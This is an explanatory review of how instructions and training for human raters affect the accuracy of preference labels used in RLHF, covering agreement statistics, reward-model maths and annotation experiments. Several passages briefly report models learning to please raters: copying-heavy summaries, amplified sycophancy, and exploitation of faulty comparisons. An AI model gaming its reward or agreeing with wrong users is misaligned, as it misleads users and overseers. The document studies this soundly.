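# Training and Instructing Human Raters to Give AI Systems More Accurate Feedback

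## What do human raters judge, and when is a judgement wrong?

Human feedback means the judgements that people make about an AI system's outputs and that developers use to train or test the system. Most of it comes from raters, people whom a developer or a contractor pays to judge outputs. Research papers also call them labelers, annotators, evaluators or AI trainers. Their most common task is the preference comparison, in which they see two or more answers to the same request and pick the best one. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and because telling a better answer from a worse one is far easier than writing a good one. Some developers also use AI-generated labels, which are judgements that a model makes in place of a rater. Lambert adds that nobody outside the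 companies knows how they balance human and AI-generated labels for their latest models.

When raters make mistakes, a model trained on their judgements can learn them, and a test based on those judgements can rank the wrong model first. Developers try to prevent mistakes mainly by writing better instructions and training the raters. How much either can help depends on the kind of mistake. Identifying a mistake first requires knowing what makes a judgement right, which is less obvious than it seems.

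### One rating task from start to finish

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) documents its rating task in unusual detail. The OpenAI team wanted a model that writes short summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man is nervous about his first ever date, which is the next day, and asks for tips. He met the girl at a festival a few days earlier. They will cycle half an hour to the beach, but it will be too cool to swim.

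Suppose a rater receives this post with two of the model-written summaries that the paper prints beneath it. Summary A includes that the poster met the girl a few days ago and that he wants to know what to bring and do. Summary B leaves out how they met but includes that this is his first ever date, that they are cycling, and that he is nervous and excited. In the study, the rater first reads the summaries without the post and writes down what each seems to mean, because ambiguities are easy to miss after reading the post. The rater then reads the post and marks, on a nine-point scale, how confident they are that one summary is better than the other.

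The researchers instructed raters to judge each summary on six qualities, listed roughly in order of weight: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They warned that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions", and said raters would learn to do this through practice and feedback. So the rater must decide alone whether the festival matters more than the nerves.

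The team added the choice to a dataset of about 65,000 comparisons and used the dataset to train a reward model, a second model that takes a post and a summary and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until the summary the rater preferred tends to get the higher number. A wider gap between the two numbers means a more confident prediction of the rater's choice. The reward model can then score summaries that no person has read.

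The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The summarizing model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and training makes summaries like the high-scoring ones more likely. The team also subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted too far from its original way of writing, partly because the reward model had not been trained on the kind of text that would result. The raters take no part in this step because the reward model stands in for them.

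Two years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the same method to a general assistant, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Their raters saw requests of all kinds and ranked four to nine answers to each. Ranking four answers yields six pairs for training the reward model, and ranking nine yields 36.

In all these tasks the rater judges only the answers on the screen. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives. If both answers contain a false statement, a rater who picks the less false answer has judged correctly.

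### Instructions and rater training

People often use "training" for anything that prepares a rater. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) used the word only for an interactive process in which labellers can get feedback on their judgements or discuss them. It counted a video or a detailed rulebook, however long, as instructions because the information flows one way.

Geiger and colleagues used this definition to examine machine learning papers that classified Twitter posts. Of the 74 papers with newly collected human labels, 11 (15%) gave any details of training, and 32 (43%) described instructions with definitions or examples. Some labellers may have received training that the papers didn't mention, and labelling tweets is a different job from comparing an AI assistant's answers. Geiger and colleagues were not very concerned by the 15% figure, because many labelling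 tasks probably need no special training.

Later surveys also show that, for much published work, readers cannot find out what the raters knew before they started. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covered 2,667 annotation tasks from language-technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers reported on training for 18.7% of the tasks and released their guidelines for 34.1%. The true rates may be lower, because the survey used a language model to extract these facts and its keyword search favoured papers that emphasise their human annotation. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the rating of AI outputs. It reviewed 284 papers in which people evaluated longer machine-written texts, and found task guidelines in only about half.

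Instructions and training tend to change together in practice, which makes their effects hard to separate. In Geiger and colleagues' own project, five students labelled the same papers each week, met to discuss their disagreements, and revised the rulebook as they went. Averaged over the questions, all the labellers gave the same answer 67% of the time in the first round and 85% in the second. By the second round the rules were clearer and the students more practised, but training can't be credited with the whole rise, because the students could also see a summary of the earlier labels and as few as two people had to agree, rather than five.

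### Three sources of a wrong label

If a rater chose summary A in the beach date example but the researchers prefer B, at least three explanations are possible, and the right response depends on which one is correct.

The rater may have been tired or distracted, and skimmed the post and missed that this was a first date, or clicked on the wrong summary. Mistakes like these are called random error because they fall in no consistent direction. If several raters judge the same pair, these mistakes mostly cancel out.

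A rater may also have a habit that many raters share, such as favouring whichever text copies more of the original wording. This is systematic error, and pooling judgements does not remove it, because raters with the same habit make the same mistake. Lambert lists several such habits, which are giving too much weight to the opening of an answer and liking length, certain formatting, or agreement with one's own views. Stiennon and colleagues report that in an earlier OpenAI summarization project, raters preferred summaries that copied text from the source, and the model learned to produce summaries that the raters liked but the researchers thought poor. A habit peculiar to one rater is an intermediate case, because it affects that person's judgements consistently, but pooling them with the judgements of raters who have other habits dilutes its effect.

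Accuracy figures alone may not show how much this difference matters. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) includes a simulated drug trial in which three annotators record side effects. The one who made random errors had the lowest accuracy, and the resulting estimate of the drug's effect was 0.62, somewhat too small. The other two were more accurate overall, but each undercounted side effects in one group of patients, and their estimates of 0.37 and 1.43 were both further from the truth.

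The remaining possibility is that the standard is unclear. Nothing in the instructions settles whether how the couple met matters more than the fact that it is a first date. Two careful raters can follow every line and choose differently, and to call either of them wrong is to appeal to a rule that nobody has written. InstructGPT shows how much hangs on the rule. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness first. For the final evaluations they had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Take a very useful answer with a serious falsehood in it, and a duller answer that is accurate. A careful rater could rightly prefer the useful one in the first phase and the accurate one in the second. (Sometimes raters differ because their values differ, and then a clearer rule may only hide the dispute.)

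Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, similarly match remedies to causes, drawing on 132 publications and ten interviews. If annotators did not follow the instructions, they suggest retraining them, giving them feedback or removing them from the project. If the instructions leave the answer open, the instructions should be revised. The third cause is that some items lack the information needed to judge them, and the project has to repair or drop these items. Harvey and colleagues cite research by Zhang and colleagues (2025) on managers who confused these causes by treating all low agreement as annotator error, and so rejected the work of large numbers of people and declined to pay them. If the task was unclear, replacement annotators would have disagreed just as much.

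In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate labelling errors due to the annotators from those due to the items. They used 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators had decided whether the second sentence followed from the first. Error rates varied much more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the statistical model's scale), and the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. That ratio is partly a result of the method, since the team identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves, and four annotators are too few to show much about how annotators differ. Still, the result is evidence that bad labels don't come mainly from bad raters.

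### Agreement, chance and accuracy

Developers seldom have an answer key, so they usually check raters by measuring how often they agree. If two raters judge ten comparisons and make the same choice on eight, their agreement rate is 80%. Chance inflates this rate, since two raters choosing by coin toss would agree on about five of the ten.

Chance-corrected measures of agreement account for this. The best known, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here that is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected from guessing, and 1 is perfect agreement.

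The correction for chance agreement is larger when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters check 100 answers for safety, each flags ten as unsafe, and they agree on 88 of the 100. If each had flagged ten answers at random, both would say "safe" 81% of the time and "unsafe" 1% of the time, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, which makes this 88% agreement a weaker result than the earlier 80%.

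*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common rule of thumb that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. But Harvey and colleagues find no settled threshold, and kappa can be misleading when nearly all the ratings are the same. *ragR* (2026), which describes a software package for question-answering systems, reports a test in which two annotators differed on only one of 30 statements but had a kappa of exactly 0. One of them had marked every statement as supported, so the formula put the agreement expected by chance at 29 out of 30, the same as their actual agreement.

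Neither measure shows whether the raters are right. If the longer answer is better in six of ten comparisons, two raters who always pick the longer one will agree on all ten but be right on only six. Geiger and colleagues warn that agreement statistics look fine when instructions are vague and everyone misunderstands them in the same way. For the same reason, a group with higher agreement is not necessarily more accurate. The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data had passed a screening test and agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that had taken no such test agreed 77.3% of the time. This difference does not show that screening made raters worse.

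To measure accuracy, a project needs an independent standard, usually gold items, which are test items with known answers mixed into the work. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a trained in-house team averaged 91% accuracy on 210 gold items, and all three raters agreed on 81% of the whole dataset. More experienced annotators had supplied the gold answers, so even this accuracy figure measures agreement with people the project had reason to trust more.

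### From agreement to accuracy: a worked example

With some assumptions one can work backwards from agreement to accuracy. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, two researchers comparing the same pair of summaries agreed 73% of the time. Assume that each comparison has one right answer, that every researcher finds it with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent. With only two options, two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

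p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

The solution is p ≈ 0.84. Two people who are each right 84% of the time will disagree on more than a quarter of the comparisons, so raters can have a low agreement rate even when their judgement is fairly good.

The raters agreed with researchers 72% of the time. If researchers are right 84% of the time and the two make errors independently, a rater's chance q of being right satisfies 0.84q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.72, so q is about 0.82. If three such raters judge each pair independently, all three are right about 56% of the time and exactly two are right about 36% of the time. The majority is therefore right about 92% of the time, which removes more than half of a single rater's errors.

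This large gain raises the agreement rate only slightly, because the researcher used for comparison is still wrong 16% of the time. Even a panel that made no errors would match that researcher on only 84% of pairs. A majority vote of three raters should match on about 78%, and the study reports 77%, up from 72% for single raters. The same assumptions imply that two raters should agree with each other 71% of the time, and the reported figure is 72%.

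The fit is good, but it does not prove the assumptions, and independence is the most doubtful of them. At the opposite extreme, everyone would get the easy pairs right and guess at random on the hard ones. Agreement of 73% would then mean that they guessed on 54% of the pairs and that each researcher was right only 73% of the time. The majority of three random guesses is no more accurate than one, so pooling would not have raised agreement with researchers. It rose to 77%, which is evidence against that extreme. But difficulty did vary, and agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest. Because difficulty was uneven, 84% is probably a little too high.

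The figures also come from different subsets of the data. The 73% is for pairs of summaries by one particular model, while the 72% and 77% are for training comparisons that several raters had judged. On the pairs behind the 73%, single raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time. The same calculation would imply that those raters were right 90% of the time, more often than the researchers whose judgement defined quality. Sampling error could explain this, since the 73% has a margin of plus or minus four points, and that margin alone puts the researchers' accuracy anywhere between 81% and 87%.

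The most fundamental assumption is that there is one right answer. RLHF makes a similar assumption, since it presumes an underlying human reward function that governs the feedback, as *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) notes. If researchers and raters all lean towards longer summaries, the calculation treats that shared preference as the right answer. And if "better" means different things to different people, there is no single p to solve for. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which can mean informative to one rater and comforting to another.

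The assumption seems acceptable for these summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that most of their disagreements came from mistakes and unsettled standards more than from fixed differences in taste. But people also give way in discussion, so we can't tell from the 95% how often they settled on the better summary.

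## How do raters' errors change the trained model?

Raters' choices affect the trained model only through the scores that a formula computes from them. Random mistakes do limited harm because they shrink the score difference between a good answer and a bad one but leave the good one ahead. A habit that many raters share can put the bad answer ahead, and collecting more labels then only makes the reward model learn the wrong order more reliably.

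### From comparisons to scores

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a score, r, and makes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. If A scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores 2.2 points higher, its chance is 90%. The difference in scores is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. A 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1, which have a logarithm of about 2.2.

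Developers adjust the scores until the formula predicts the raters' choices as well as possible. This training minimizes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*). If the model gave A a 90% chance, the penalty is 0.1 when the rater picks A and 2.3 when the rater picks B. Over many such comparisons, the average penalty is lowest when the predicted chance equals the share of comparisons that A won. The reward model therefore reproduces the raters' shares, including the effect of their errors.

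### Random errors shrink the difference

Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer A, but slips of attention flip 20% of the labels. Raters then choose A 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of the time. Most labels still favor A, but the log-odds fall by about half, from 2.2 to 1.05. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an equivalent case, in which a rater judges some items properly and guesses on the rest. Flipping 20% of the labels has the same effect as guessing on 40% of the items.

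Collecting more labels for a pair makes the majority more likely to rank the two responses correctly despite slips. A majority of three raters would pick A about 97% of the time if none of them made slips, but with slips it takes 13 raters to reach the same figure. Developers rarely buy 13 labels for one pair, but a reward model also averages out slips when it learns from many similar pairs.

Extra labels do not restore the lead, which settles at 1.05. Even if every careful rater preferred A, it would win only 80% of the time, so no lead can exceed 1.39. As a result, the scores distinguish a slightly better answer from a far better one less clearly than they should. A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for this by calculating (0.74 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2), which recovers the original 0.9.

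### Shared habits can reverse the order

Now suppose that the shorter of two answers is better by 1.0 in log-odds. Raters who judged only quality would choose it 73% of the time. But these raters also like length, and the longer answer's extra length adds 1.5 to its log-odds. The longer answer ends up 0.5 ahead, so they choose the better answer only about 38% of the time, and a majority of 101 labels favors it less than 1% of the time.

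The habit reverses only pairs whose difference in quality is smaller than the habit's effect. If the shorter answer were better by 2.0, it would still win 62% of the time. Pairs with smaller differences may become more common as models improve and both answers are good.

The reinforcement learning step then magnifies the error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In the idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(score × training strength). In the length example, if half of the model's original answers are long and all the long ones score 0.5 more than the short ones, training raises the share of long answers to 62% at a strength of 1 and to 88% at a strength of 4.

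Shapira and colleagues show that weak training increases sycophancy whenever answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that correct them. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if the average favours correction. In their experiments, scores favoured agreement on a substantial share of prompts, and which type of answer scored higher predicted which way the model's behaviour changed. Human raters do seem to favour agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of human preference data in which answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred.

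Rater training is worth more when it weakens a habit than when it reduces slips, because more labels can make up for slips but not for a habit. In the first example, cutting slips from 20% to 10% raises A's win rate from 74% to 82%, and seven labels are then as useful as 13 were before. The developer could have bought more labels instead. In the second, weakening the raters' preference for length from 1.5 to 0.8 brings the better answer's win rate back above half, to 55%, which extra labels could not do.

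Training that makes raters more careful without correcting their preference for longer answers can even make the better answer win less often. If the raters with this preference also flipped 20% of their labels, the better answer would win 43% of the time. Eliminating the flips would lower that to 38%.

### Experiments with faulty labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how much harm a given error rate does. They trained a large reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth, which let them produce comparisons with whatever error rate they wanted. They then trained a small language model on these comparisons using direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model itself and needs no separate reward model. Finally, they counted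 how often the small model's outputs beat those it had produced before training.

Below an error rate of 30%, each 10-point increase in the error rate lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong but did harm at 50%, where the labels carried no information.

Gao and colleagues put the error rate in real preference data at 20% to 40%, which would include the rates where harm starts to rise. But they count a label as wrong when it differs from a reference such as an expert's choice, and experts make mistakes too. They also tried concentrating the errors on close pairs, which did not significantly change the harm at a given error rate. This result does not cover systematic error, because none of their conditions included a consistent bias such as favouring longer responses.

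A newer model showed a similar tolerance for random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, using automatic tests in place of raters, and inverted some of the test results at random. The model scored 89.0 out of 100 with accurate results. The score fell by less than one point when up to 20% of the results were inverted and by two points at 30%, though given the margin of error, the drop at 20% could be almost three points. It fell sharply once 40% or more were inverted.

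These inversions were the least harmful kind of error because the researchers chose them at random again each time the model attempted a problem, so they averaged out. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that judged whether the code would pass, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. They did only one training run with each judge, and the comparison can't separate the effect of how many errors the judges made from the effect of what kind they were.

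Human errors that stay in the data do more damage. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, took 600 items from a popular dataset of questions paired with database queries. One researcher proposed corrections, a second checked them, and together they found errors in 372 of the items (62%). The team trained five models, the largest with 685 billion parameters, on both the original and corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original answers, which shows that large models don't simply overcome human mistakes in their training data. The same wrong answers appeared in every pass through the data, so the errors didn't average out. The people who wrote these queries were supplying reference answers rather than comparing outputs, so the figures may not carry over to preference comparisons.

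*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studies supervisors who can't judge well. In most of its experiments, a small language model supervised a larger one. The small model first wrote example answers for the larger one to imitate (supervised fine-tuning). It then compared pairs of the larger model's answers, and the researchers used these comparisons to train the larger model further with direct preference optimization (DPO).

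Imitation made the larger model more accurate than its supervisor at mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. DPO then improved the model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. When the comparisons came from an answer key instead, DPO improved the model on the mathematics problems, so the faulty comparisons were at least part of the reason for the earlier poor results.

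Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. With a weak penalty, the model exploited the errors in the comparisons. A penalty strong enough to prevent this also stopped the model from unlearning the mistakes it had imitated. They had more success when they used the same comparisons to decide which example answers to replace, then repeated the imitation step from scratch.

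The error rate alone probably doesn't explain why DPO failed here, since Gao and colleagues saw improvement with 45% of labels wrong. A more likely reason is that a weak supervisor repeats the same mistakes, although the poor example answers also contributed.

The results with human raters were milder. Ye and colleagues told recruited workers to spend between 30 seconds and a minute on each comparison of answers to everyday instructions. With a weak penalty, DPO quickly improved the model and then levelled off. The researchers note that this most resembles their simulations with reliable comparisons, so the time limit may not have made these raters very unreliable. DPO failed outright with small models as supervisors, and that finding applies to human raters only to the extent that they make similar mistakes.

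### Does it help to discard doubtful comparisons?

If careless labels are the problem, keeping only the comparisons on which raters agree might help. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, using a simulated figure learning to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of movements, and the majority decided the label. The researchers then trained the figure on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random. They scored each result against a figure trained on the task's true reward, with 1.0 meaning equal performance.

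| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

High agreement between raters did not guarantee useful labels. Selecting for agreement did worse than chance on two tasks, and its advantage on the third was within the normal variation between runs. The test was small, with only 173 usable pairs, and the highest and lowest groups shared 27 of them. Over all of training, though, the raters' agreement rose while the figures trained on their labels fell behind those trained on error-free synthetic labels.

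Lin and colleagues found the opposite for language models. They trained a reward model on a public dataset of human comparisons, then dropped the pairs whose two responses it scored similarly. A second reward model trained on the rest was better, despite having less data. When GPT-4 judged a sample of the pairs, it agreed with the original human label less than half the time on the fifth of pairs with the closest scores, and 83% of the time on the fifth with the largest score gaps.

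The number of labels per pair may explain the conflict. The language dataset had one label for each pair, so on close pairs the label was little better than chance. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating the true split on such a pair to within 10 percentage points would take between 28 and 97 labels, depending on the desired level of certainty. Metcalf and colleagues had 50 labels per pair, and their majority vote had already removed most of the random error. Discarding the contested pairs therefore removed little noise, and it also removed the examples that teach fine distinctions.

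Gao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Dropping close pairs helped when errors were concentrated on them, even though it removed more than half the data, but had no effect when errors were spread evenly across all pairs. They identified the close pairs using the same scores that defined the correct answers, which a real developer could not do. How well automatic error detection works also depends on the pattern of errors. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested a leading method for detecting randomly flipped preferences in simulated control tasks. They found that it could do much worse when errors depended on features of the item. In most of those settings, methods that did not try to detect errors outperformed it.

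### When cleaner labels are worth paying for

If errors are random and affect fewer than about a fifth of the labels, a developer with plenty of comparisons gains little from making each label more accurate. The choice between careful and careless labels then depends mostly on price. In the earlier example, where seven careful labels replaced 13 careless ones, careful labels save money if each costs less than about 1.9 times as much as a careless one.

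Cleaner labels improve a model more when error rates approach 40%, because each additional mistake then does more harm. They also help more when the errors are systematic, or when the dataset is small and the model sees each item many times. Zhu and Kang's corrections had a large effect because the errors were numerous and persisted. An algorithm designed to compensate for wrong labels did not reliably recover the lost accuracy.

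A developer can reduce the effect of wrong labels without cleaning all of them. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, kept 5% of the labels in three datasets clean and flipped some of the rest, with a flip rate that varied from answer to answer. They used the clean labels to estimate how likely each of the others was to be wrong, and adjusted the training to correct for it. On one dataset, ordinary training produced a reward model that predicted the true labels worse than a constant guess (an R² of −0.19). The correction raised the R² to 0.34, while a correction that assumed one flip rate for all answers raised it to only 0.10. Language models trained with the corrected reward models also scored higher on safety tests. Enlarging the clean set made almost no difference when 5% of the other labels were wrong, but a clear difference when 15% were.

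In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a similar division of labour on real data. People checked a small set of comparisons under a strict protocol, and language models labelled far more, using those human judgements as examples. The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model beat every earlier open one on seven benchmarks, and the team's tests indicated that both the human checking and the amount of data contributed.

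Both methods concentrate spending on a few labels that determine how the developer treats all the others. Those labels must come from people who do not share the habit being corrected. If the checkers also prefer longer answers, the clean set will make that preference look correct.

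## Do clearer instructions reduce errors?

Clearer instructions reduce errors when raters don't know what counts as a good answer, but longer instructions are not necessarily clearer. In one large experiment, more than doubling the length of the written instructions had no significant effect, while adding pictures of difficult cases cut serious mistakes by about a third. Most of the evidence comes from people marking images or labelling text, so applying it to comparisons of AI answers takes some guesswork.

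### What instructions can settle

Without a shared marking scheme, trained graders can give the same answer very different scores. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people trained in grading business-school cases each wrote their own marking schemes and used them to score the same AI answers. Their schemes differed by an average of 3.6 criteria, and their scores for one answer ranged from 0% to 100%.

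The simplest remedy is to define the words in the question. Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, show how, using an invented guideline for ranking summaries of film reviews. In condensed form, the vague rule and its repair look like this:

| Vague | Usable |
|---|---|
| Rank the summaries by relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence. | Rank the summaries separately on each point. Relevance: does it capture the key points of the review? Consistency: do its facts match the review? Fluency: is each sentence grammatical and well written? Coherence: do the sentences fit together? If two summaries are equally good, give them the same rank. |

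The last sentence of the revised instruction tells raters what to do in an edge case. Without it, some would pick a winner at random and others would leave the item blank.

Definitions are not enough when the rater has to choose one overall winner, because one answer may be more relevant and the other better written. The instructions then need to rank the criteria. Ruan and colleagues reproduce a real guideline for comparing image captions, in which raters choose the more descriptive or figurative caption, but an irrelevant caption can never win unless both are irrelevant. That rule puts relevance above style. (They still class the guideline as flawed, because it doesn't define the task or specify clearly enough what makes a caption better.)

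In the beach date example, a rule that facts about the event matter more than how the couple met would favour summary B, but it would not help with a post about a dispute with a landlord. A guideline for many topics therefore needs either broad rules, which leave more to the rater's judgement, or many narrow ones.

Rating scales need clear definitions too. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), reviewers looked for faults in tests of AI systems and rated them from 0 to 3, with a definition for every point. A 2 meant a clear fault that did not seem to affect the validity of the test, and a 3 meant one that changed how often systems passed. To choose between them, a reviewer judges whether the fault altered the results instead of deciding how bad "severe" is.

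Examples can convey rules that are hard to put into words. *CyberDualEval* (2026) asked raters to score hacking tasks on their potential for misuse, and gave them tie-breaking rules and worked examples covering several types of software vulnerability. These additions seem sensible, but testing whether they reduce errors requires giving different instructions to comparable groups of raters.

### More text or more pictures?

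Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) ran such an experiment in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*. They recruited 864 annotators to outline surgical instruments in images from keyhole operations. Of these, 156 worked for four annotation companies and 708 were crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Together they labelled 234 distinct frames 60 times each, producing 14,040 labelled images.

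Each annotator received one of three sets of instructions. The minimal version defined the instruments and covered the most common cases. The longer version added detail, counterexamples and rare cases, such as text overlaid on the image. The illustrated version added marked-up pictures, including some of rare cases.

The researchers had high-quality reference outlines, so they could measure accuracy directly instead of using agreement between annotators. They counted a severe error when the overlap score for at least one instrument was zero, which happens when an annotator misses an instrument or marks something that isn't one.

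| Instructions | Length | Change in severe errors (median of five providers) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 7 slides, 168 words | (starting point) |
| Longer text | 10 slides, 446 words | 0.4% more than with minimal text |
| Longer text with pictures | 16 slides, 961 words | 33.9% fewer than with longer text |

Longer text in the instructions had no statistically significant effect on severe errors overall. The change ranged from 31.7% fewer severe errors at one provider to 14.8% more at another. When the instructions included pictures, severe errors fell at all five providers, by 13.6% to 52.3%.

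Rädsch and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounted for the type of annotator and the difficulty of the image. In this model, the odds of a severe error with the illustrated instructions were 0.37 times the odds with minimal text (plausible range 0.28 to 0.50). If annotators made severe errors on half of the images with minimal text, they would make them on about 27% with the illustrated instructions.

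Most of the improvement came on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or crossed instruments. Once annotators had found an instrument, they outlined it about equally well whichever instructions they had. The pictures in the instructions seem to have mainly taught people what to mark.

In a survey of 298 professional annotators, respondents named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of lapses in concentration. They also believed that thorough descriptions and images would both improve quality, but the experiment supported only their belief about images.

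The difference between groups of annotators was larger than the difference between instructions. Professionals' odds of making a severe error were 0.09 times those of crowdworkers, even though the crowdworkers needed at least 5,000 accepted tasks and a 98% acceptance rate. The pictures also helped professionals more, reducing severe errors by a median of 34.4%, compared with 13.6% for crowdworkers. But the groups used different software, and the professionals had more practice because each labelled 72 images, while each crowdworker labelled four. Rädsch had also been an employee of understand.ai, which sponsored the annotations.

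The result for pictures also has weaknesses. Every provider received the minimal text first, the longer text at least ten days later, and the illustrated version last. This order kept the better instructions from influencing earlier rounds, and no annotator took part in more than one round. But if a company happened to assign stronger staff to the last round, their skill could be mistaken for an effect of the pictures. The illustrated version also had more than twice as many words as the longer text, so its advantage may not come from the pictures alone.

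Marking images is also a different job from judging prose. A picture can show annotators what a half-hidden instrument looks like, and they can look for the same thing in the next image. The nearest equivalent for AI answers is a worked example, which is a pair of answers with the better one marked and the reason explained. It probably also helps by showing raters what to look for, but the next pair may differ from the example in many ways at once, and the rater has to work out which differences matter. Tests closer to a rater's job include giving people only written instructions for spotting machine-written text, and rewording the comparison question.

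### Better instructions or more checking?

A developer could instead keep the same instructions and pay someone to correct the results. *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches using 57,648 outlined images from 924 annotators. At the four annotation companies, 34 experienced workers reviewed the annotators' outlines and corrected any they thought needed it. The researchers obtained the outlines from before and after this review.

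Reviews improved the annotations only slightly. When annotators and reviewers had the longer text or the illustrated version, the median overlap with the reference did not change at two companies and rose by less than 2% at the other two. Reviews did not help substantially with the minimal text either, and most of the severe errors remained. Annotators with the illustrated instructions and no reviewer did far better than annotators with minimal text and a reviewer.

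Reviewers may have added little partly because they worked from the same instructions as the annotators, so they were missing the same rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers with the illustrated version of the instructions also added little.

Review did help with some images, including those with underexposed, crossing or partly hidden objects. Rädsch and colleagues therefore suggest improving the instructions first and concentrating reviews on difficult images. For preference comparisons, this would mean sending a second rater only the pairs likely to be difficult, if the developer can identify them in advance.

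The two studies used the same surgical dataset and sets of instructions, and apparently the same 708 crowdworkers, so the later one does not independently confirm that pictures help. The later study also found that about 20% of the crowdworkers' images were spam, meaning deliberately poor work submitted for the payment, which better instructions are unlikely to fix. The companies produced no spam, and their median price was 61% lower.

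### How instructions can add errors

Examples can teach people patterns that the author didn't intend. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets for testing language models. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading instructions with examples. On average, 73% of a dataset's examples shared one pattern of words, which also appeared in about 61% of the workers' questions. In one dataset about how long events last, every example contained "how long", and so did 88% of the questions.

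This match could have occurred because "how long" is the natural way to ask about duration. To check, Parmar and colleagues had graduate students write questions from the same instructions, with and without the examples. The students used "how long" in 68% of their questions when they saw examples and 38% when they did not. So the phrase is partly natural, but the examples made it much more common. For a dataset on working out whom a text refers to, the figures for "What is the name" were 32% and 8%. Only ten people took part, but the effect was large in both tasks.

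The copied patterns also affected the models. A model trained only on questions that followed the pattern scored an average of 55.9 on test questions that also followed it and 42.2 on those that didn't. A larger model had a smaller gap, scoring 54.5 and 50.

These workers were writing questions, whereas a rater who chooses between two answers has no wording to copy. A rater could still learn the wrong lesson from an example. If the better answer in every worked example is longer or has bullet points, raters may conclude that the developer wants length or formatting. Since they would all have read the same examples, the instructions would have created a systematic error.

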